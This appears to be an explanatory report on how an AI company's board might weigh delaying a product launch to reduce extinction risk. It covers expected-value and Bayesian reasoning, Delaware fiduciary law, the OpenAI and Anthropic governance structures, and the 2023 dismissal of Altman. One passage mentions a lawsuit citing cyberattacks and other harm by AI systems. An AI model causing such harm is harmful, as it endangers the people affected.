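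The 2026 panel comes closest. Its experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, a gap of 8 percentage points. If a six-month delay moved the world one eighty-thousandth of the way from the rapid scenario to the slow one, it would lower the chance of that catastrophe by one in a million. That sounds achievable for a leading company. But nobody on the panel estimated how far one company's delay would move the world, and if rivals took that company's place, the delay could fail to slow progress or even speed it up. The two scenarios may also differ in ways that no delay would change.

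The Delphi experts likewise thought that "pragmatic" efforts by companies and governments would cut the five-year figure for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. They did not say which efforts, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge not asking them which ones would work.

Estimates of asteroid risk rest on better evidence. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* puts the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a million per century. Searches costing roughly $100 million had ruled out an imminent one. The estimates of both the risk and the value of searching come from geology and astronomy, and an outsider can check them. A board has no comparable evidence about how competitors would respond to a delay.

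### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the advisers do estimate the net benefit of every step the board could take, and their errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that if the board picks the step with the highest estimate, it should expect the actual benefit to fall short of that estimate. A step can rank first because it is good or because the advisers happened to overrate it, and usually it ranks first for both reasons.

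In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With six worthless options and a standard deviation of $30 billion, the highest estimate would average about $38 billion.

The problem is worse when some estimates are rougher than others. Advisers might misjudge the value of another safety report by a few million dollars, but the value of letting the company fail by hundreds of billions. Letting the company fail is therefore far more likely to be ranked first by mistake. A board that considers only one proposal is still subject to the curse, since whoever brought the proposal probably chose it from several.

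### Karnofsky's adjustment

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to correct each estimate before comparing it with the others. The correction starts from a prior, which describes what values were plausible before seeing the estimate, and moves further towards the estimate the more reliable it is.

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for doing this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). In his example, most people would trust a restaurant's 4.75-star average from 200 reviews more than another's 5-star average from three. To account for this, a beer-rating site he describes gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Three perfect reviews then produce a score of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

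For estimates of value, Karnofsky used a formula that Amodei, years before he ran Anthropic, had worked out for him. Let x be the estimate, e its typical error, m the average of the prior and s the prior's spread, with e and s measured as standard deviations. If both the prior and the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, then

adjusted value = m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

The delay's expected benefit was $104 billion and its cost $10 billion, so x is $94 billion. Suppose the typical error is $30 billion. Suppose also that, before hearing from the advisers, the directors thought that unusual actions by boards were worth nothing on average, with a spread of $1 billion. In billions,

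94 × 1 / (1 + 900) ≈ 0.1

An apparent gain of $94 billion has shrunk to about $100 million. If the directors had instead thought that such actions lose $1 billion on average, which is hardly a cynical view of corporate upheaval, the result is

−1 + 95 / 901 ≈ −0.9

and the board should launch on time.

Boards often try to be cautious by applying a rough discount, such as assuming a 90% chance that the advisers are completely wrong. The delay would then have an expected benefit of $10.4 billion, still just above its cost. Karnofsky objects that such discounts bear no relation to how weak the estimate is or how surprising it is. In his model, a bigger claim can even lead to a smaller adjusted estimate. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claimed value of X has a standard error of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and a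 claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Pascal's mugger therefore weakens his case by raising his offer, and people can refuse him without rejecting expected-value reasoning.

Karnofsky objected to treating a rough calculation as if it were the expected value, not to maximising expected value as a goal. He also doubted that people could usually do the adjustment by formula, because the prior depends on what one compares the action with. A director could compare the delay with other product delays, with other attempts to reduce extinction risk, or with all the decisions boards have made in a panic. Each comparison gives the prior a different spread, and the result depends on that spread. If the spread is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the delay is worth $9.4 billion after adjustment, rising to $47 billion if the spread is $30 billion.

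### Why the shape of the prior matters

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replies that Karnofsky's examples get their result from a prior that already rules out large values. Under a normal prior, a value ten standard deviations from the average is about 10²² times less likely than the average. With a standard deviation of $1 billion, the advisers' $94 billion is 94 standard deviations out. The directors would have been effectively certain, before hearing from the advisers, that no value could be that large, and it is hard to see what experience could justify that certainty. Some decisions in nuclear crises plausibly mattered much more than this prior allows.

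A fat-tailed prior gives extreme values a small probability instead of practically none. Suppose the directors think there is a 99% chance that this is an ordinary decision, with the spread of $1 billion as before, and a 1% chance that it is a rare one with a spread of $100 billion. Both kinds average zero. If the decision is ordinary, its true value is close to zero, and the advisers' estimate of $94 billion is too high by more than three times their typical error, which happens less than once in a thousand times. If the decision is rare, that estimate is unremarkable. It is about 26 times more likely in the second case, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the decision is rare rises from 1% to about 21%. If it is rare, the adjusted value is $86 billion. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives about $18 billion, more than 170 times the answer from the normal prior.

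So the delay passes comfortably if the directors started with a 1% probability that they might face a decision of this kind. With a probability of 0.1%, the result is about $2.3 billion. Both starting points seem reasonable, and a board would have no data for choosing between them. The calculation also assumes that the $30 billion figure for the error is correct. If the advisers' errors are fat-tailed, as the disagreements among forecasters suggest, a wildly wrong estimate is more likely than one in a thousand, and the adjustment should be larger.

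Advisers who know that most grand plans fail may already have lowered their figure. If a sceptical board lowers it again for the same reason, it counts that doubt twice. The board should ask what the advisers allowed for before it applies any formula.

### The particle colliders

Shrinkage usually moderates dramatic estimates. Faulty reasoning can also make a danger look too small, and the standard example comes from physics.

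Around 1999 some people worried that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Part of their argument was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made a similar argument from the observed rate of supernovas and concluded that the chance of disaster was below one in 50 million.

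In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from the other review, by Busza and colleagues, allowed for 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. These figures were upper limits, not best estimates, and Busza and colleagues also had theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets impossible. Kent objected that the limits alone could not justify going ahead. In the same terms as the six-month delay, 120 lives at $13 million each come to about $1.6 billion.

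Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) raised a deeper problem in *Probing the Improbable*. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so calculating the figure to more decimal places would not help.

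Experts do make such mistakes. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Even if a safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster may be tiny, as most physicists thought it was for the colliders. The practical remedy is to have several arguments that would not all fail for the same reason. When critics questioned the theory that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate, physicists produced a second argument, based on the survival of dense stars, that did not depend on that theory.

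Karnofsky and Ord argued about this in the comments under GiveWell's post. Karnofsky thought the collider paper used the sort of discount he opposed, by assigning a chance that the whole argument was wrong and calculating from there. Ord answered that his approach was Bayesian, but that a normal or log-normal prior was the wrong one for such cases. Despite this disagreement, both held that one should adjust a calculated estimate towards what one would have believed without the calculation. For the colliders, this means raising the estimate.

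The same equation applies to the delay. The advisers' model of how rivals will react is certainly less reliable than the physics of cosmic rays. If there is one chance in ten that they have misjudged the rivals, and in that case the delay would raise the risk of extinction by ten in a million, then the average effect is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+10) = +0.1 in a million

The delay now makes extinction slightly more likely, although the advisers are 90% likely to be right.

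### Cluelessness

In the worst case, the board cannot say which direction is more likely. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The first, which she calls simple cluelessness, arises because every act has unforeseeable consequences. Helping someone across a road changes the traffic, which changes who meets whom and eventually which people are born. Greaves thinks this is harmless for decision-making, because for every story in which helping leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does.

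Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A delay gives safety researchers time, but it may also put a careless rival in the lead, drive away the staff who care most about safety, or persuade a government that companies can regulate themselves. These considerations are not symmetrical, so the board cannot treat them as cancelling out.

Suppose the directors know that the delay will change the risk by one in a million, but not whether it will lower or raise it. To justify the $10 billion cost, they need to be about 55% confident that it will lower the risk. At 50% confidence, the delay has an expected loss of $10 billion, and at 60% it has an expected net gain of almost $11 billion. The decision therefore depends on a few percentage points of confidence, and few directors could say whether they were 52% or 58% confident.

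GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* suggests that people should be slower to act on a probability when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it, even if the probability is the same. One formal way to express this is to use a range. The directors say "somewhere between 40% and 70%" instead of 55%, and treat every number in the range as a permissible opinion. They then need a rule for choosing, because the expected value of the delay is positive for some of those numbers and negative for others.

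The most permissive rule, called maximality, forbids an option only if some alternative is better according to every opinion in the range. Here it allows both delaying and launching, which reflects the disagreement but doesn't help anyone decide how to vote. It can also let you turn down a guaranteed gain, a problem Adam Elga described in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same event, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Together they pay $5 whatever happens, but if your probability ranges widely enough, the rule lets you refuse each bet when it is offered. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that a sensible person would judge the two bets as a pair.

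A more cautious rule, maximin expected value, chooses the option whose worst expected value is best. Its answer can depend on an apparently innocent choice about bookkeeping. Suppose the directors take two views seriously:

| View | Extinction risk if the company launches | Extinction risk if it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers need the time | 5.0001% | 5.0000% |
| A careless rival would take the lead | 4.0000% | 4.0001% |

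The worst-case risk is 5.0001% for launching and 5% for delaying, so the rule favors the delay, which is better by $94 billion after its cost. But a board could easily set launching at zero, as company accounts would, and measure each option only by the change from there. The worst case for the delay is then a loss of $114 billion, and the rule favors launching. The first method is the correct use of the rule, but it makes the decision depend entirely on the more pessimistic view, which may be more pessimistic for reasons unrelated to the delay.

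### Refusing to estimate

A director who leaves extinction out of the discussion and decides on ordinary business grounds still relies on an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk. Nobody has to defend that estimate, because nobody has written it down. The delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by one in 10 million, so a board that launches because the effect is too uncertain to quantify acts as it would if it had judged the effect to be smaller than that.

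Refusing to act on such estimates usually favours whatever the company had already planned. This has some merit, because ordinary practice reflects a lot of experience and a drastic mistake may be impossible to undo. But the argument is weaker when the plan is to release something new. Launching is then as much an intervention as delaying, and experience with earlier products may be a poor guide to the new one. A further question is how sure directors should be before they take a drastic step, and any answer has to cover drastic steps already in the business plan.

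Directors who do not know the direction of an effect can also pay for a study. Suppose they are evenly split on whether the delay would lower or raise the risk by one in a million, and would therefore launch without more information. A study with a 60% chance of being right would favour the delay in half of all cases, and in those cases delaying would be worth $10.8 billion. The study is therefore worth about $5.4 billion before the board sees the result, provided it doesn't hold up the launch. This assumes that the directors would change their votes in response to the result, and that they can tell how often such studies are right.

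## What does the law allow directors to do?

Directors who trust their estimate still need the right to act on it, which is premise 4 of the argument. They usually have the power to act. A Delaware board can vote by majority to hold back a product, replace the chief executive or turn away an investor. It is harder to settle what their duties allow, and people who argue about this often confuse what directors may do, what they must do, and who can sue them. A board may be free to delay a launch without being obliged to, and it may have an obligation that nobody can enforce.

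### Care, loyalty and the benefit of the doubt

A director's fiduciary duty has two parts. The duty of care requires directors to find out what they reasonably can before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves or anyone else.

When stockholders challenge a decision, Delaware courts usually apply the business judgment rule. The courts presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had nothing personal to gain. If the stockholders can't rebut this presumption, the court upholds the decision as long as it has some rational business purpose. A judge would not check whether the delay cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million.

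The business judgment rule can protect directors with eccentric motives. In the Illinois case *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a stockholder sued because the Chicago Cubs refused to install lights for night baseball. He alleged that the team's president considered baseball a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the stadium. The court dismissed the suit, partly because a declining neighbourhood could also hurt the team.

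The opposite decision gets the same protection. Directors who read a report that gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, discuss it properly and launch anyway have also exercised business judgment.

Directors can lose the protection of the business judgment rule by acting too hastily. The classic example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk from the chief executive, but had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement. Although the price was nearly 50% above the market price, the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent, and the case settled for $23.5 million. The court saw no emergency that could excuse the rush, so directors who faced a real one could presumably move faster. But closing a company on the basis of one presentation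 would closely resemble what Trans Union's directors did.

Since 1986, Delaware has let corporations adopt charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and such provisions are now common. The provisions do not cover disloyalty or bad faith, and a court can still block a careless decision before it takes effect.

### The duty to watch for disaster

The business judgment rule covers only decisions, so it does not protect directors who never consider a danger. In the *Caremark* case (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Plaintiffs must show that the directors made no such effort or knowingly ignored problems the system revealed, and few succeed.

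A stockholder of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sued its directors after its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the board had no committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, the most important risk in the business. Model safety is presumably as central to an AI company as food safety was to Blue Bell, so a board with no way of learning about dangerous capabilities would be exposed to a similar suit.

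However, *Caremark* claims normally concern violations of law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the signs of the subprime mortgage crisis, because misjudging a business risk is not the same as tolerating illegality. The same reasoning may protect directors whose company sells a lawful product with a small chance of causing extinction. Legislators can change this. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a company that ignored its own plan would be breaking the law, and its directors would have a duty to notice. Even then, *Caremark* requires a board to oversee the risk but not to delay anything.

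### Whose benefit counts

Directors of an ordinary corporation can breach their duty of loyalty even when their motives are admirable. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. Its two controlling stockholders, who were also directors, adopted a takeover defence to preserve its public-service culture after their deaths. The defence made it costly for eBay, which owned 28%, to increase its stake. The Court of Chancery struck it down, holding that directors who choose a for-profit corporation cannot openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders. Courts examine takeover defences more strictly than ordinary decisions, so a decision to delay a product would get more deference than the Craigslist defence did.

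The fact that stockholders would also die in a catastrophe gives directors little legal basis for acting to prevent one. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that the company's directors should protect his whole portfolio, which Meta's conduct could damage by harming the wider economy. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because directors owe their duty to stockholders as investors in that one company.

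Suppose an ordinary corporation worth $500 billion is considering the six-month delay. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million protects an expected $500,000 of its stockholders' wealth. If stockholders bear $8 billion of the $10 billion cost, the delay costs them 16,000 times what it protects. Nearly all of the $104 billion benefit goes to people the directors do not represent.

The delay would probably survive in court anyway. Dangerous products bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and a board can honestly cite any of these as its reason. But if the directors record in the minutes that the delay will hurt stockholders but is worth it for humanity, they give a plaintiff the kind of admission that defeated Craigslist's defence. Inventing a business reason would be worse, because that is bad faith. Letting a healthy company fail is very hard to defend on any account of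 stockholders' interests.

Directors have even less discretion when they sell the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer merely because they distrusted him with a public forum (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). By the same logic, an ordinary AI company's directors could find it hard to turn down a reckless buyer who offered the best price.

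### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

Delaware created the public benefit corporation to loosen this constraint. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. They need not give the three equal weight. Under the statute, directors satisfy the requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

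The delay easily passes that test because extinction would materially affect everyone alive. Letting the company fail is less certain to pass, because the directors would be giving up the stockholders' entire stake, and there is little case law on how far directors can favor other interests over those of stockholders.

Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of their interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Those who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million when that is less. Anthropic said it created its trust partly because the corporate form permits directors to balance interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders.

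A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors must serve its purpose, and the state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. If they conclude in good faith that the purpose requires closing a profitable business, they may close it.

| Form | Whose interests directors serve | Six-month delay | Letting the company fail | Who can sue over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders | Lawful with an honest business reason | Very hard to defend | Stockholders |
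| Public benefit corporation | A balance of stockholders, people affected and a stated benefit | Lawful if informed and disinterested | Uncertain | Stockholders above the ownership threshold |
| Nonprofit | Its stated purpose | Lawful if it serves the purpose | Lawful if it serves the purpose | The attorney general, and in some cases members or directors |

If a company becomes insolvent, its creditors can also sue its directors on its behalf, so directors who let it fail may have to answer to creditors as well as stockholders.

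In the two for-profit forms, people who lose money from a delay can sue the directors, but members of the public endangered by a launch generally can't sue them for breach of fiduciary duty. Other law, such as product liability, lets the public sue the company, but mostly after the harm has happened, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Despite its name, the Charter is not a legal instrument. It is separate from the certificate of incorporation, which creates a corporation and sets its purpose, and a member of the public could not sue to enforce it. The nearest legal equivalent is in the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI when it restructured. The memorandum says that the nonprofit's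 directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. In Delaware the attorney general represents those beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies in this case as "all of humanity".

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds about 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against stockholders' financial interests as they usually would. This rule is in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, so it binds the directors under corporate law and is not just a promise to the two states.

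If $8 billion of the cost of the six-month delay falls on stockholders, OpenAI's directors would have to leave it out and count only the $2 billion that falls on everyone else. The delay would then break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about one in 50 million, compared with one in 10 million when the full $10 billion is counted. A director could still argue that lost revenue would hamper the mission, which might justify counting some of the $8 billion.

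The memorandum does not define "safety issue". Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is clearly one. Dismissing a chief executive whom directors distrust on safety could be one too, or it could be an ordinary personnel decision. Directors must balance stockholders' interests with others in an ordinary decision, but they cannot consider stockholders at all when deciding a safety issue.

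The business must sign a contract giving the foundation's Safety and Security Committee what the memorandum calls an effective approval right over the business's actions on safety. The committee's chair has no seat on the business's board but can attend its meetings. Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is also only an observer on the business's board, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Most of the foundation's directors serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". California's remedy is annual training on the duties directors owe to each board, which seems modest given the sums involved.

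The arrangement can also end, because the foundation keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control or to a change in the business's mission. The memorandum gives the attorney general time to object but no explicit veto. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

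Critics disagree about how much this is worth. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original proposal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who considered the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that the committee had twice formally asked for delays. This is some evidence against Weissman's view, although requests do not show whether the committee could impose a delay that the company opposed.

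### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and they opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic remains a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". The words "long-term" may matter, because letting a $500 billion company fail in order to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million was justified only by counting future people, and this purpose gives Anthropic's directors a legal basis for counting them.

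According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders share a special stock that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other stockholders therefore have almost no say and cannot easily vote out a board that delays a product.

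The Trust's majority on the seven-seat board is weaker than it sounds. Ortutay reports that the Trust directly elects three directors, and that the founders and other stockholders elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on this committee. She is the chief executive's sister. If the other six directors split evenly over whether to dismiss him, the seventh could cast the deciding vote.

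Before the listing, in early October, the Trust's directors held half of the filled seats, not a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes four Trust seats, one of them vacant, and notes that the chief executive could break a tie.

The Trust also cannot tell its directors how to vote, because they owe their duties to the company. Gadinis points out that trustees who disagree with a decision must make the effort to remove directors, and may not be able to remove a majority. It is also unclear which decisions reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to leave decisions about releasing dangerous models to its directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but OpenAI's committee has a documented power to stop a release.

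It is less clear whether anyone can override the Trust. Loops found nothing in the pre-listing certificate that let other stockholders do so, but noted that the agreement governing the Trust is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees, who have their own class of stock with limited votes, side with them. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' stock lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds it. The Trust's stock has no expiry date, so the Trust's influence should grow as the founders leave, which could take decades.

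Under the statute, the listing also made it easier for stockholders to sue over how the directors balanced their duties. They now need $2 million of shares. Without a listing, they would have needed $30 billion of shares at the $1.5 trillion expected value that KSL gave for Anthropic. The rule applies equally to investors who think the company delays too much and to those who think it delays too little, so an investor who strongly fears extinction could sue with $2 million of shares. The lenient legal test would make the claim hard to win.

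### What the courts have settled

No court has decided how far an AI company's directors must go to honour a mission about humanity. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial but ended in May 2026 because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached any duty to the mission or whether the company's restructuring was lawful.

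On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a more ambitious suit, now pending, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks and other harm by AI systems, and on company leaders' warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity.

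The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, and do not allege a breach of fiduciary duty. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the development of superintelligence among the practices they call unlawful. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, but in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice. Groups worried about a future catastrophe may therefore be able to sue. Persuading a judge that building advanced AI is itself an unfair business practice looks considerably harder. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

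If the plaintiffs won, the directors would lose their discretion, since a board has to obey an injunction whatever its own estimate of the risk. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case shows how a public estimate can become evidence against the company its author runs.

### Does a probability estimate give legal cover?

The law gives directors considerable latitude to approve a delay. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they chose with reasonable care, on matters within the experts' competence. A written estimate that the board has questioned and compared with alternatives is strong evidence of an informed decision, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

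Directors must estimate how much their own vote would change the risk. If they cite only a survey of the total risk, they have not informed themselves about this. The duty of care requires them to ask how rivals would respond before they spend $10 billion, but it does not require an accurate number, which nobody could supply.

A larger expected benefit also doesn't change a corporation's purpose. If an ordinary corporation's directors admit that an action is bad for stockholders, they are no more loyal if its expected benefit to humanity is $130 quadrillion than if it is $104 billion. When OpenAI's directors decide on safety, only the benefit to humanity counts. A memo that justifies a decision by its expected benefit to humanity could therefore help OpenAI's directors defend that decision, but be used as evidence against the directors of an ordinary corporation.

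An estimate also doesn't cure a conflict of interest. If a director who owns a stake in a competitor votes to halt a product, the court will want to know about the stake and may stop presuming that the director acted in good faith, whatever the advisers calculated.

A high estimate creates a legal risk for directors who launch. The business judgment rule should still protect a considered decision to go ahead. But stockholders with a proper reason can demand to see board records, and a memo giving a 10% chance of catastrophe that the board never discussed would help a plaintiff in a *Caremark* case. This gives companies a bad incentive not to write estimates down, although a board with no record of considering its main danger is in the same position as Blue Bell's.

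The business judgment rule does not protect directors who intentionally break the law. In the *Disney* case (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described acting with intent to violate the law as bad faith, with no exception for good motives. Criminal law has a defence of necessity, but it generally requires an imminent harm and no lawful alternative. Breaking the law for a one-in-a-million reduction in a risk spread over decades would meet neither requirement. The rule also leaves the company's other obligations in place, so a customer can still sue for damages if the delay breaches their contract.

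The legal protection for directors applies only in court. When OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, in 2023, employees and investors forced his return within days without going to court.

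## Why did OpenAI's board remove its chief executive, and why did it fail?

At the start of 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. That day Sutskever and the three independents dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. On 21 November they agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

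The board was small because its members could not agree on new ones. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, relays a press report that they had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should replace departed directors. Those departures gave Altman's critics a majority. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025, for Musk's lawsuit, that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman.

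### The memo

Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever then talked to all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

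He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo also repeated claims about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. Sutskever had heard these claims from Murati and did not check them. Murati's claim about Altman came from a conversation with another colleague. The memo named several employees who could confirm parts of the story. Sutskever said he had not thought to speak to them, and he did not remember the directors discussing whether to do so.

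One accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that autumn. The memo said Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought the model had to go before the internal deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but he later realised he had only heard about it second-hand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his mind.

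The accusation may still have been true. Murati testified, apparently about the same episode, that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model could skip the review (Peters, 2026). Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy, and the trial ended without a finding on this point. In 2023, the directors would have learned more from a call to Kwon than from additional screenshots.

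The directors also had their own evidence. According to trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised that nobody had told the board. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but Toner's account agrees with hers.

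*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives more specific complaints. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had run a trial of GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said he did not benefit from it.

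### The dismissal and the return

Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志, based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. The board's public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest.

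The directors made Murati interim chief executive. She pressed them for a fuller justification and began working to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on Murati's interview with Bloomberg. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed and later testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed.

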